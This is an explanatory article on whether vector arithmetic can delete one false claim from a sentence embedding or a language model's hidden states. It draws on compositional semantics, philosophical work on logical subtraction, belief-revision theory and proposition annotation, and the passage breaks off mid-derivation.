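# Can one false claim be subtracted from the vector representation of a sentence?

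## What it means to remove a claim from a vector

Language models and text encoders turn text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and compute with them. A search engine compares the vector of a query with the vectors of documents, and a chatbot computes its next word from vectors. Because vectors are easy to add and subtract, researchers have long asked whether this arithmetic corresponds to anything in the meaning of the text. A narrower question is whether simple arithmetic can remove one false claim from the vector of a sentence that also makes true claims, and leave the rest as it was.

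The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" makes two claims. A claim, or proposition, is anything in a sentence that can be true or false. The first claim is true, but the second is false because Curie won two Nobel Prizes, for physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911. Deleting the last five words removes the false claim from the sentence. Removing it from the sentence's vector is harder because the vector consists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and each of them may depend on the whole sentence.

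Sentences that mix true and false claims are common. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sub-Sentence Encoder* that a piece of machine-generated text usually makes more than one claim, and that these claims can differ in truth even within a single sentence.

### Vectors, embeddings and hidden states

A vector of two numbers is an arrow on a flat sheet. The vector (3, 4) goes three steps right and four steps up, and its length is 5. Adding two vectors means adding their matching numbers, so (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2), and subtraction works likewise. The same rules apply to vectors with more than two numbers.

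Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the dot product of the vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Length does not affect the result, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though the second is twice as long.

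Orthogonal projection, in the sense that matters for editing, sets a vector's component along a chosen direction to zero. For a vector x and a direction d the formula is

x′ = x − [(x · d) / (d · d)] d.

Projecting d = (1, 0) out of x = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Projection removes however much of d each vector contains, while subtraction removes the same fixed amount from every vector.

A sentence embedding is a single fixed-length vector that an encoder produces for a whole sentence, however many claims the sentence makes. A language model produces many more vectors. It splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each token a vector, and updates the vectors through a sequence of layers. The vector at one token position and one layer is a hidden state, which Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, write as h with indices t for the token and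 l for the layer. A model with 40 layers that reads 13 tokens therefore has 520 hidden states, and anyone editing a claim has to choose which of them to change.

Researchers train linear probes to find out what such vectors contain. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers and compares it with a threshold. For example, a probe trained on thousands of embeddings could detect whether a sentence makes a claim about prizes. Probes can mislead, though. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, tested whether sentence embeddings carry the number of claims in a sentence. In their Wikipedia data, that number has a correlation of 0.749 with the number of tokens, so a probe that seems to detect the number of claims might be detecting length. They therefore also compared sentences of exactly equal length. They add that a linear probe gives only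 a lower bound on the information in an embedding, since a nonlinear method might extract more.

### Additive composition and the parallelogram test

The simplest hypothesis about how claims sit in a vector is that they add up. For a sentence s with claims p₁ to pₖ, write

E(s) = v(p₁) + … + v(pₖ) + r.

E(s) is the sentence's vector. Each v(p) is the vector that a claim p contributes, and it must be the same in every sentence. The interaction term r is what remains of E(s) after every v(p) is subtracted. Composition is additive when r is zero. The equation holds for any encoder because r includes whatever the claim vectors don't account for, so whether a claim can be subtracted depends on how r behaves.

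There are good reasons to expect some interaction between claims. *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2024) discusses older models that add up word vectors to get a sentence vector. In its example, these models give "hot" the same contribution in "hot summer" and "hot topic", even though its meaning depends on the noun. Claims that share a subject, as the two about Curie do, could interact in a similar way.

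In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) test whether an item's embedding is the sum of vectors for its attributes. They make a table A with a row for each item and a column for each attribute, put a 1 wherever the item has the attribute, and stack the items' embeddings into a matrix U. Solving AX = U gives X, which contains one vector per attribute. They then solve the system with one item left out, predict that item's embedding by adding its attributes' vectors, and measure how far the prediction is from the real embedding.

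*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) notes that even when a set of embeddings decomposes perfectly into a sum, the vectors in the sum are never unique. For example, adding (5, 5) to every birthplace vector and subtracting (5, 5) from every prize vector leaves all the totals the same. The difference between the vectors for two values of the same concept does stay fixed, according to *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026). So there is no absolute vector for "won three Nobel Prizes", but at best a definite shift between a sentence with the claim and the same sentence without it.

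That shift is what the parallelogram test examines. Let A be "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", let B be "Marie Curie studied in Paris", and let p be the claim that she won three Nobel Prizes. A+p and B+p are the sentences with p joined on. From the definition,

E(A+p) − E(A) = v(p) + [r(A+p) − r(A)]

E(B+p) − E(B) = v(p) + [r(B+p) − r(B)].

If the interaction terms are all zero, both right-hand sides reduce to v(p). Adding the claim then shifts both embeddings by the same vector, so the four points are the corners of a parallelogram.

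The best-known case comes from word vectors, where man − woman should equal king − queen. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) works through an example with the same structure, in which the shift from unpublished to published is the same for a writer as for a nonwriter. Qin and colleagues apply the same test to hidden states, where the parts are a person's name and that person's role in a family tree. A change of role should produce the same shift whatever the name.

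For example, suppose that E(A) = (2, 1), E(A+p) = (3, 3) and E(B) = (4, 0). Adding the claim shifts A's vector by (1, 2), so additive composition predicts that E(B+p) = (4, 0) + (1, 2) = (5, 2). If the encoder does produce (5, 2), subtracting the shift measured on A from E(B+p) gives exactly E(B).

Suppose instead that the encoder produces E(B+p) = (6, 1). The shift for B is then (2, 1) rather than (1, 2), so the test fails. Subtracting (1, 2) from E(B+p) gives (5, −1), which differs from E(B) by (1, −1). *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantity that measures this error, the pairwise interaction component. For four vectors arranged like these, it is, up to sign, a quarter of E(A) − E(A+p) − E(B) + E(B+p), which here is (0.25, −0.25). It is zero exactly when the four vectors form a parallelogram.

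It matters that the shift comes from another sentence. Subtracting E(A+p) − E(A) from E(A+p) always gives E(A), but computing that difference requires already having E(A), the vector the subtraction is meant to find.

The shifts must match in length as well as direction. Suppose E(B+p) is (6, 4), so the shift for B is (2, 4). Its cosine similarity with (1, 2) is 1, but subtracting (1, 2) removes only half of the claim's contribution. More generally, Trager and colleagues point out that additive structure requires the differences to be equal, not just to share a direction. Some measures in the literature are looser. For example, the "parallelism score" in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measures how well a concept's shift keeps its direction from one context to another, so shifts of different lengths can still get a perfect score.

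A successful probe also doesn't show that a claim can be subtracted. In the failed case above, where E(B+p) = (6, 1), a probe that adds the first number to twice the second gets 4 for A, 4 for B, 9 for A+p and 8 for B+p. A threshold of 6 detects the claim every time, even though subtraction cannot cleanly remove it from these vectors. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* contains a more general version of this gap between detecting a claim and removing it. For four entities and two features, the most compact arrangement that permits exact readout must form a parallelogram, but a less compact arrangement can permit exact readout without forming one.

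### Deletion, truth-mark erasure and correction

"Removing the false claim" can mean at least three things, each requiring a different result. A toy vector of three numbers shows how they differ. The first number represents the claim about Warsaw (1 if the sentence makes it). The second is the number of prizes claimed (0 if the sentence makes no claim about prizes). The third is +1 if everything in the sentence is true and −1 if something is false. The Curie sentence is then (1, 3, −1).

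Deletion is an edit whose result represents the sentence without the claim. The target is the vector of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", which is (1, 0, +1). (Claims can overlap, so the right target is not always this obvious.)

Truth-mark erasure is an edit after which a linear classifier can no longer detect whether the content is true or false. In the toy case it produces (1, 3, 0), which keeps the whole claim about three prizes and removes only the mark of its falsehood. This is a little optimistic, because a classifier learns from a whole collection of sentences. If every false sentence in the collection has "three" where every true one has "two", the classifier can use the second number to separate them, and erasing the mark would also mean erasing some of the content.

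Correction is an edit that makes the model behave as if a true claim had replaced the false one. The natural target is (1, 2, +1), the vector for "won two Nobel Prizes", but correction is defined by the model's behaviour, and quite different vectors might produce the same answers.

Deletion, erasure and correction can each succeed without the others. A perfect deletion leaves the vector of a true sentence, which a truth classifier can still identify as true. The edited vector no longer gives a model the number of prizes, so the model might answer "two" from its training, or something else. A perfect erasure leaves the number three in place, so the model can still repeat it. A correction could push the model's output towards "two" without removing anything from the vector, and a probe would still find "three" in the hidden states.

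A correction can also be partial, because one claim bears on many questions. Qin and colleagues gave models a small family tree in which Alice has a daughter, Beth, and then replaced selected internal vectors with ones from a prompt about a different family. The models still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but when asked for Beth's mother, they named Daisy, a woman from the other prompt. An edit to the Curie claim could in principle fail in the same way. The model would answer "How many Nobel Prizes did Curie win?" correctly but still give the old answer to "Who won three Nobel Prizes?"

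### Removal without full additivity

Full additivity is a demanding condition, and *Linear Spaces of Meanings* observes that embeddings picked without any special structure will not meet it. Deleting a single claim takes less. It is enough that

E(s) = v(p) + g(everything else),

where g can be as tangled as it likes. If the encoder fuses Curie's birthplace and her studies into something that no sum could reproduce, that does no harm to the removal of the prize claim, so long as the prize claim stays out of the tangle. A lemma from Trager and colleagues makes this exact: an embedding splits in this way if and only if every interaction component that mixes p with something else is zero. With three claims there are four possible interaction components (three pairs and one triple). Full additivity needs all four to vanish. Removing the prize claim needs three, and the pair formed by the other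 two claims may interact freely.

The condition can be even weaker if the editor knows the context. Trager and colleagues describe embeddings that are additive in two factors while a third stays fixed, but that lose the common shift when the third varies. The prize claim might produce one shift in sentences about scientists and another in sentences about novelists. The editor would then need to subtract a different vector for each group.

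Projection also works when the claim shifts sentences in the same direction but by different lengths. In the earlier case, the claim shifts A by (1, 2) and B by (2, 4). Projecting out the direction (1, 2) turns both A and A+p into (1.2, −0.6), and both B and B+p into (3.2, −1.6). This removes the claim from both sentences, whereas subtracting the fixed vector (1, 2) would leave half of the claim's shift in B+p. But projection also damages E(A), which was (2, 1), because it had a component along that direction even without the claim.

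Removing a claim's direction leaves the rest of the sentence's representation intact when nothing else in the sentence is encoded along that direction. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which independent parts of a model's prediction problem occupy orthogonal subspaces, so projecting out one subspace leaves the others unchanged. Additivity alone does not guarantee this, because the part vectors in an additive embedding are generally not orthogonal, as Trager and colleagues note.

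A claim may also separate cleanly in only part of the vector. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) applied the parallelogram test to the hidden states of word pairs, checking whether Athens − Greece equals Beijing − China. It tested the raw hidden states, then tested them again after multiplying them by matrices meant to isolate particular kinds of information. If a claim passed the test after such a multiplication, the result would show which part of the vector to edit, though the edited part would still have to be put back into the full vector.

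Studies of word vectors and sentence embeddings are mostly relevant to deletion. They include Guo and colleagues' reconstructions and a test in which Li and colleagues try to rebuild a sentence's embedding from the embeddings of its claims. Truth-mark erasure draws on the search for truth directions, along which the hidden states of true and false statements separate, and on linear methods for erasing a concept from a representation. The evidence on correction comes from studies of binding inside language models (how a model records which attribute belongs to which entity) and from experiments that change a model's hidden states while it runs.

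## What should be left when a claim is removed

Subtracting one vector from another always gives a vector. To judge whether that vector is right, an editor has to know what the sentence would have meant without the claim. Sometimes that is obvious, but sometimes there are several defensible answers, or no answer. Much of the difficulty comes from entailment. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

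It is easy to say what should be left when a sentence joins independent claims. In *Semantic Arithmetic*, Yablo subtracts "snow is cold" from "snow is cold and white" and is left with "snow is white." Likewise, removing the prize claim from "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" leaves the claim about Warsaw, because her birthplace does not limit how many prizes she could win.

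Removing a claim is different from denying it. Philosophers call a statement lawlike if it would be a law of nature if it were true. Lawlikeness is therefore lawhood minus truth, but Yablo points out that a lawlike statement can still be true. Similarly, the edited Curie sentence should leave open how many prizes she won. If it entails that she did not win three, the edit has added a claim, even though that claim is true.

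### Logical subtraction

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if he subtracts the fact that his arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. The usual answer is that he tried to raise it. Yablo (2012), in *Explanation, Extrapolation, and Existence*, explains why this fails. A gust of wind might lift the arm while he is trying to raise it, in which case he tried and the arm went up, but he did not raise it. "He tried effectively" is too strong, because it entails that the arm went up, so nothing has been subtracted.

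Robert Jaeger argued in 1973 that the question rests on a false assumption. As Yablo recounts the argument, exactly one number added to 2 gives 5, but more than one statement can be joined to "my arm goes up" to give "I raise my arm". In the snow example, "snow is white", "snow is white and cold" and "snow is white if it is cold" likewise all combine with "snow is cold" to give "snow is cold and white". Morton (2014), in a review of Yablo's book *Aboutness*, makes the general point that conjunction has no simple inverse, so no operation can take "P and Q" together with Q and always return P. Vector addition does have an inverse, so vector arithmetic gives an answer even where there is no definite content for the answer to represent.

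James Hudson proposed in 1975 that when several candidates would do, the weakest should count as the difference. The weakest statement that combines with B to give A is "if B then A", using the logician's "if", which makes the whole statement true whenever B is false. For the Curie sentence this gives "if Curie won three Nobel Prizes, she was born in Warsaw". She did not win three, so this is true wherever she was born. Hudson's rule always gives an answer, but in this easy case the answer loses the claim that she was born in Warsaw, which should have been kept.

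The missing requirement seems to be that the remainder be independent of the claim removed. Humberstone (2000) holds in *Parts and Partitions* that a theory of logical subtraction needs a non-standard notion of independence. His model case is two statements, each entirely about a separate region of space.

Yablo uses two stories to show that the standard notion is inadequate. In one, Bert says at the start of a party that some people have arrived, but no one he likes. He then remembers that he hasn't checked the basement and takes back the second part. "Some people have arrived" should remain. But the two parts cannot both be false, because if nobody has arrived, then nobody Bert likes has arrived. Strict independence is therefore too strong a condition, since it requires every combination of true and false to be possible.

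In the other example, the standard test removes too little. Someone says that your dog Rex barks too much, then withdraws the claim that Rex barks too much. Only the claim that your dog is Rex should remain. But the test would also keep "Your dog barks too much", which is strictly independent of "Rex barks too much" because you might have owned another dog. That claim should go too, because Rex's barking is the reason your dog barks too much.

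Yablo therefore considers what makes a claim true or false. A claim P is free of B if whatever actually makes P true could still hold with B false, or, when P is false, whatever makes it false could still hold with B true. The remainder A − B is the sum of A's consequences that are free of B. If adding B back to this sum does not give A, then A − B is undefined.

"Curie was born in Warsaw" passes easily, because her birth there makes it true however many prizes she won. Raising an arm does badly. A few of its consequences, such as the intention to raise the arm, don't depend on the arm going up, but even combined with the arm's movement they don't add up to raising it.

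In his 2012 paper, Yablo sorts cases by how far the unwanted claim can be extracted. "These triangles are the same size" can be extracted completely from "these triangles are congruent". This leaves "these triangles are similar", whose truth depends only on the triangles' shapes. "This tomato is red" cannot be extracted at all from "this tomato is scarlet", because no natural property added to red makes scarlet. Removing "Bert's arm goes up" from "Bert raises his arm" is an intermediate case. If Bert is dead, he fails to raise his arm for reasons that go well beyond the arm's staying down, so the remainder is plainly false. If he is alive and tries without success, the remainder probably has no truth value.

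The account depends heavily on the notion of what makes a statement true, and Morton considers Yablo's treatment of that notion unfinished. Still, the account produces sensible results for simple sentences. It also predicts that subtraction will sometimes fail. *The Limits of Subtraction* (2017), a commentary, likewise argues that in some cases nothing interesting remains after a subtraction.

### When one claim contains another

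"Won three Nobel Prizes" entails "won a Nobel Prize". What an edit should leave depends on which of the two is false.

Tolstoy never won a Nobel Prize, so the false claim to remove from "Tolstoy won three Nobel Prizes" might be the weaker claim that he won at least one. That claim cannot be removed while "won three" stays, because winning three entails winning at least one. If the winning is removed too, "three" does not remain as a claim of its own. Yablo lists a similar case among his failed subtractions, the attempt to subtract "I swam" from "I swam three laps".

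The claim that Curie won three Nobel Prizes is false, but it implies that she won a Nobel Prize, which is true. Cutting the last five words of the sentence removes both claims, and an editor might want to keep the true one. Yablo (2014), in *Aboutness*, calls a statement partly true if it has parts that are wholly true, and he doesn't count every consequence as a part. "Snow is white" is part of "snow is white and expensive", but "snow is white or expensive" is not part of "snow is white", even though it follows from it. Without some such limit, removing a false claim would leave endlessly many true consequences, such as "Curie won three Nobel Prizes or Paris is in France".

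Under the freedom test, "Curie won at least two Nobel Prizes" could survive the edit, because her two real prizes make it true and are compatible with her not having won three. This result is odd because keeping that claim is almost a correction rather than a deletion, and only someone who already knows Curie's record could do it. Both the shorter sentence and one that keeps "won a Nobel Prize" are defensible targets, so a fair test of the edit should accept either.

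### Claims inside other claims

Some relative clauses can be removed as easily as a second conjunct. In "Marie Curie, who won three Nobel Prizes, was born in Warsaw", the name identifies the subject, so the sentence still works without the clause. In "The woman who won three Nobel Prizes was born in Warsaw", the clause identifies the subject, and removing it leaves a sentence that no longer picks out anyone. An editor could replace the description with "Marie Curie", but only by knowing whom the writer meant.

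The second sentence presupposes, or takes for granted without asserting, that exactly one woman won three Nobel Prizes. A presupposition can sometimes be removed cleanly. France has no king, but Yablo observes that "The king of France is in this chair" still strikes people as false. The chair is empty, which would be a good reason to reject the sentence even if France had a king. "The king of France is bald" offers no such independent reason, and people find it hard to call true or false. The Warsaw sentence also lacks one. "Some woman who won three Nobel Prizes was born in Warsaw" is false because no woman has won three, and that reason contradicts the presupposition. Removing the presupposition leaves little more than the claim that some woman was born in Warsaw.

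The words of a false claim can also appear in a sentence that doesn't make the claim. "If Curie won three Nobel Prizes, she holds the record" doesn't state how many she won. "Curie did not win three Nobel Prizes" is true. "Ann believes that Curie won three Nobel Prizes" is a claim about Ann, and may be true. None of these sentences needs an edit, and a method that responds to any mention of three prizes would damage all of them.

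"Ann knows that Curie won three Nobel Prizes" is different, because nobody can know something false. The claim even survives negation, since a reader of "Ann doesn't know that Curie won three Nobel Prizes" will normally conclude that Curie did. Subtracting the claim about the prizes from the sentence about Ann's knowledge is one of the puzzles Jaeger saw as parallel to Wittgenstein's. Ann's belief should remain, but a true belief isn't always knowledge, because it can be a lucky guess. According to Yablo, Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge doesn't divide into an inner state and an outer fact.

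### Giving up a belief

*On the Logic of Theory Change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) treats a similar problem for beliefs. It represents what someone believes as a set K that contains everything its members entail. Giving up a belief q is called contraction, and the resulting set must meet several conditions. It must contain only beliefs that were in K, and it must not contain q unless q is a logical truth. Adding q back must restore all of K, a condition called the recovery postulate.

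Suppose a text reads "Ann was in Paris on Monday, and if she was in Paris, she missed the meeting." Call the first claim p and the second "if p then q". Together they entail q, that Ann missed the meeting, although the text never states this outright. But q is false, because Ann attended. Removing q means giving up p or the conditional, since keeping both would still entail q.

There are four possible situations, depending on whether Ann was in Paris and whether she missed the meeting. The text permits only the one in which she was in Paris and missed the meeting. To stop entailing q, it has to permit at least one situation in which she attended.

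| Situation newly permitted | What the result entails | Given up |
|---|---|---|
| Ann was in Paris and attended | Ann was in Paris | The conditional |
| Ann was elsewhere and attended | Ann missed the meeting if and only if she was in Paris | That Ann was in Paris |
| Both | If Ann missed the meeting, she was in Paris | Both of the text's claims |

All three results satisfy the 1985 conditions, so choosing between them requires a selection function, which ranks the options by how much the believer wants to keep each one. Fuhrmann's *When hyperpropositions meet* (1999) builds a similar choice into the proposition itself by attaching to it a set of further propositions that fixes the order in which someone may retreat from it.

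Logic doesn't determine this choice. "Ann was in Paris, and she missed the meeting" entails exactly what the text above entails, so it produces the same K and the same table. Yet almost anyone who deleted the second half of that sentence would keep the claim that Ann was in Paris. The wording shows which claims the writer put forward as separate, but K doesn't include the wording. The Curie sentence has the same form. The postulates allow an edit to drop the claim that she was born in Warsaw and keep "Curie was born in Warsaw if and only if she won three Nobel Prizes".

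The recovery postulate is the disputed one, and it explains the strange wording in the second row of the table. If we give up p, keeping only the stated conditional, "if Ann was in Paris, she missed the meeting", does not satisfy recovery, because adding q to it does not bring back p. The result must also keep the reverse conditional, "if Ann missed the meeting, she was in Paris", which is not in the text.

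Sven Ove Hansson's objection concerns Cleopatra's children, but it also works with prizes. A reader learns from a book that Curie won three Nobel Prizes, then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up even the belief that she won any. Later the reader learns from an encyclopedia that she won a Nobel Prize. By recovery, the belief in three prizes also returns, because the reader must have kept the belief "if she won any, she won three". This result seems wrong. Makinson replied that the example draws on the reader's reasons for each belief, which K does not include. His reply defends the postulate for sets of beliefs without recorded reasons, but an editor of text usually knows where the claims came from.

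Yablo's requirement that adding B back must give A is the same as recovery. When this requirement fails, he concludes that there is no remainder, whereas contraction always produces a result. (The bottom row of the table is also Hudson's weakest difference.) Subtracting a fixed vector always satisfies the vector version of recovery, because adding it back restores the original. Projection doesn't, because it moves sentences whose vectors differ only along the erased direction to the same point.

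### How annotators divide sentences into claims

All this assumes that someone can list a sentence's claims, and people who try disagree a good deal. In *PropSegmEnt*, Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues (2022) collected more than 45,000 claims that trained annotators marked in Wikipedia and news text, and they estimate that around 90% of sentences that convey any information make more than one claim.

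An annotator marks each claim by selecting words from the sentence that needn't be adjacent. The selection should correspond to a distinct fact that a reader learns from the sentence and include every word relevant to that fact. No claim may be equivalent to a conjunction of the others. A sentence about the art collection of "The Andy Warhol Museum in his hometown, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania" yields three claims, one of which is that Warhol's hometown is Pittsburgh, even though no verb in the sentence asserts it.

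When a sentence embeds one claim in another, annotators following the guidelines mark only what they think the writer wants the reader to accept as fact. For a quotation, that can be the quoted claim, the fact that someone said it, or both. Under this rule, "Ann believes that Curie won three Nobel Prizes" would normally yield only a claim about what Ann believes.

Chen and colleagues concede that there is no single correct way to split a sentence into claims. Three annotators split each sentence, and two of their claims counted as a match if the words common to both made up at least 80% of the words in either. Agreement between annotators was 0.57, where 1 means that every claim has a match, so roughly four in ten claims had no match in the other annotator's list.

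A false sentence can count as a match for a true one if they share enough words. "Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes" is false, but five of its six words make up the true sentence "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes". The overlap is 83%, so the two would count as the same.

Annotators also disagree on how many claims a sentence contains. In the Wikipedia part of the data, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.735 between annotators' counts for the same sentence. Two annotators differed by 2.03 claims on average, although the reference lists contain only about 4.2 claims per sentence. Automatic systems follow other conventions. For one sentence about a basketball draft, the *PropSegmEnt* annotation has six claims, while an older rule-based extractor extracted three and a neural one extracted two.

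The sub-sentence encoder, a model that produces a separate vector for each claim, also needs such a list. To train it, Chen and colleagues used language models to split news sentences into claims, 3.32 per sentence on average. They treated two claims from different sentences as the same when an automatic judge classified each as entailing the other. Discarding a claim's vector may not remove every trace of the claim, because the encoder processes the whole sentence before it averages the vectors of each claim's words. The vector for the claim about Warsaw may therefore still contain information about the prizes.

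### A test based on entailment

Annotators agree much better about what follows from a text than about how to divide it up. In *PropSegmEnt* they also judged whether a given claim followed from another document on the same topic. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.84 for these judgements, compared with 0.63 for which words belong to a claim that two annotators had both found. (Contradictions made up only 0.2% of the labels, so the choice was nearly always between "follows" and "does not follow".)

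This is a reason to define a correct deletion by what the resulting sentence entails. The result must not entail the removed claim or anything that entails that claim. It must still entail every claim of the original that is free of the removed one, in Yablo's sense. It must not entail anything the original didn't, including the denial of the removed claim. The test doesn't require recovery, so it can require Ann's belief to survive even though that belief and the claim about the prizes don't together entail that she knows it. If several results are defensible, any of them passes.

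A vector entails a claim only under some method of reading it. Depending on the representation, that method could be comparing it with the vector of a target sentence, running a probe for each claim, or asking a language model questions about it. If the edited vector can be turned back into text, an entailment classifier can check the text for each claim. Li and colleagues tested a classifier that judged whether a claim belonged to a sentence, and it was right 92.8% of the time. It recognised 98.1% of the claims that did belong, but also accepted 16% of claims taken from other sentences in the same article. Such a classifier would more often wrongly report that a deleted claim is still there than miss one that survived.

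Some of those results are errors only if the surrounding text is ignored. The classifier accepted "Timothée Chalamet is an actor" as following from "He began his acting career in short films", which is correct if the surrounding article identifies "he" as Chalamet. An editor needs to decide before the test whether to allow such context. The table below is based on the sentence alone.

| Original sentence | Must no longer follow | Must still follow | Optional |
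|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes | Curie won three Nobel Prizes | Curie was born in Warsaw | Curie won a Nobel Prize |
| Ann knows that Curie won three Nobel Prizes | Curie won three Nobel Prizes | Ann believes that Curie won three | Curie won a Nobel Prize |
| Ann believes that Curie won three Nobel Prizes | Nothing, as the sentence doesn't claim it | Ann believes that Curie won three | Nothing |
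| Ann was in Paris on Monday, and if she was in Paris, she missed the meeting | Ann missed the meeting | Neither claim in particular | Either of the two claims, but not both |
| The woman who won three Nobel Prizes was born in Warsaw | A woman won three Nobel Prizes | Some woman was born in Warsaw | A woman won a Nobel Prize |

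## Adding and negating word vectors

The simplest way to make a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. Subtraction is then exact, because the interaction term is zero by construction. Subtracting the vectors for "won", "three", "Nobel" and "Prizes" from the sum for the Curie sentence leaves the sum for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and". It is less clear how much of a sentence's meaning the sum captures. Most of the evidence on this comes from distributional semantics, which derives the meanings of words from the contexts in which they occur.

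### Vectors from co-occurrence

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so a record of a word's contexts can serve as a rough representation of its meaning. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (Tian, Okazaki and Inui, 2015) gives the example of a text containing "your tax rate is generally less than". To build a vector for "tax", a program counts how often every other word appears within five words of "tax" in a large collection of text. The vector has one number for each of these context words.

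Raw counts mostly show which context words are common in general. Researchers therefore often convert them to pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a word a and a context word c is

PMI(a, c) = log [P(a | c) / P(a)].

P(a) is the probability of a in general, and P(a | c) is its probability near c. If "tax" is eight times as likely near "income" as in general, then with base-2 logarithms the PMI is 3. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a negative PMI means the words tend to occur apart.

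Skip-gram, a widely used method, trains vectors to predict the surrounding words instead of counting them. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) builds on a proof that in a fully trained skip-gram model, the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector equals their PMI, apart from some correction terms. Arguments about PMI therefore apply, at least roughly, to both count-based and skip-gram vectors.

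The same counting works for a phrase such as "tax rate" if the program treats it as a single word. Tian and colleagues call the result the phrase's natural vector, and the sum of the vectors for "tax" and "rate" can be judged against it. Natural vectors can't replace sums, though, because most phrases are too rare, and whole sentences are far rarer still. In the British National Corpus, which has 100 million words, about 16,000 different words occur more than 200 times, but only 46,000 of the some 256 million possible pairs of those words do.

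### Sums, products and human judgements

In studies published in 2008 and 2010, Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata compared adding two word vectors with multiplying their matching numbers. For (2, 3, 0) and (1, 4, 5), the sum is (3, 7, 5) and the product is (2, 12, 0). The product is large only where both vectors have large values. Multiplication is also harder to undo than addition. Dividing the product by the first vector recovers the 1 and the 4 of the second, but not the 5, because the first vector has a zero there.

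The 2008 test used verbs with more than one sense. "Slumped" is close to "declined" when sales slump and close to "slouched" when shoulders do. People rated how similar each phrase was to a landmark verb, such as "declined" or "slouched", and the models had to reproduce these ratings from the composed vectors. The correlation with the ratings was 0.17 for multiplication and 0.04 for addition, compared with 0.40 for people's agreement with one another. *Domain and Function* (2013), which cites both of Mitchell and Lapata's studies, still concludes that addition works relatively well in practice, and notes that neither operation is sensitive to word order.

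Blacoe and Lapata reported in 2012 that simple methods such as addition did about as well as a state-of-the-art model at comparing pairs of sentences. A later objection was that nobody had controlled for how many words the paired sentences shared. Sentences that share most of their words have similar vector sums and usually similar meanings, so a model could score well without representing how the words combine.

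*Leveraging Preposition Ambiguity to Assess Compositional Distributional Models of Semantics* (Ritter, Long and colleagues, 2015) describes a test that removes this advantage. A magnet on a refrigerator usually sticks to a vertical surface, but an apple on a refrigerator rests on top. "The magnet is on the papers" therefore describes the same spatial relation as "The apple is on the refrigerator", even though it shares more words with "The magnet is on the refrigerator". The researchers wrote 500 sentences of this kind, 100 for each of five spatial relations. They tested a classifier on 80 sentences whose individual nouns gave no clue to the relation.

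Addition did much better than random guessing, which would have been right 20% of the time, and it matched or beat the models designed for composition. It also beat a control in which the classifier received the separate word vectors laid end to end. Ritter and colleagues take this as evidence that addition captures interactions between words. But the sum is computed from the separate vectors, so it cannot contain any information that they lack. A more cautious reading is that addition puts the information into a form that this classifier could use more easily.

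### Why addition works

The success of addition has an explanation in the PMI formula. The version below follows Paperno and Baroni, in *When the Whole Is Less Than the Sum of Its Parts*. Let ab be a phrase made of the words a and b, and write

P(ab) = k · P(a) · P(b)

P(ab | c) = k′ · P(a | c) · P(b | c).

The number k measures how strongly the two words attract each other in general, and k′ measures the same thing near the context word c. If the words occur independently, k is 1. Dividing the second line by the first and taking logarithms gives

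PMI(ab, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + (log k′ − log k).

The phrase's number for c is therefore the sum of the words' numbers plus a correction, the interaction term r for c. The correction is zero whenever k′ equals k. This requires only that the context word not change how strongly the two words are associated, so they need not be independent.

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives a similar explanation for skip-gram. Because the vectors work like logarithms of probabilities, adding two of them corresponds to multiplying two distributions over context words. A context word gets a high probability only if both words make it likely, so the sum behaves like "and". This is why the vector for "Volga River" is close to the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river".

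Proofs of exact additivity require strong assumptions. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, show that under certain assumptions about the text, the sum is close to the right word's vector in distance as well as direction. Naito and colleagues point out that one of these assumptions is that all words are equally frequent. Real word frequencies are extremely uneven. Gittens and colleagues also derive a nonlinear composition rule for cases where the assumptions fail.

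Naito and colleagues try to bring real vectors closer to the ideal by subtracting the average of all word vectors, weighted by word frequency, from each one. This removes much of the difference between the dot products and PMI. With vectors from the GloVe method, it made the natural vector for a phrase such as "card game" 3.5 times as likely to rank among the 100 nearest to the sum of its word vectors.

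Even after this improvement, the arithmetic is rough. In a test with sums such as "Thailand" + "capital" = "Bangkok", the best mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer) was 0.078. That is about the score a model would get if the right word always came thirteenth. Guo and colleagues cite a related criticism by Church that striking examples like the one about kings and queens are often cherry-picked.

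### An error bound based on collocation

Tian and colleagues take a different approach and bound the error for each pair of words. They measure the distance between a phrase's natural vector and the average of its two word vectors. Every occurrence of "rate" is either next to "tax" or somewhere else. If π₁ is the share that is somewhere else, then the probabilities of the context words mix accordingly:

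p(rate) = (1 − π₁) · p(tax rate) + π₁ · p(rate elsewhere).

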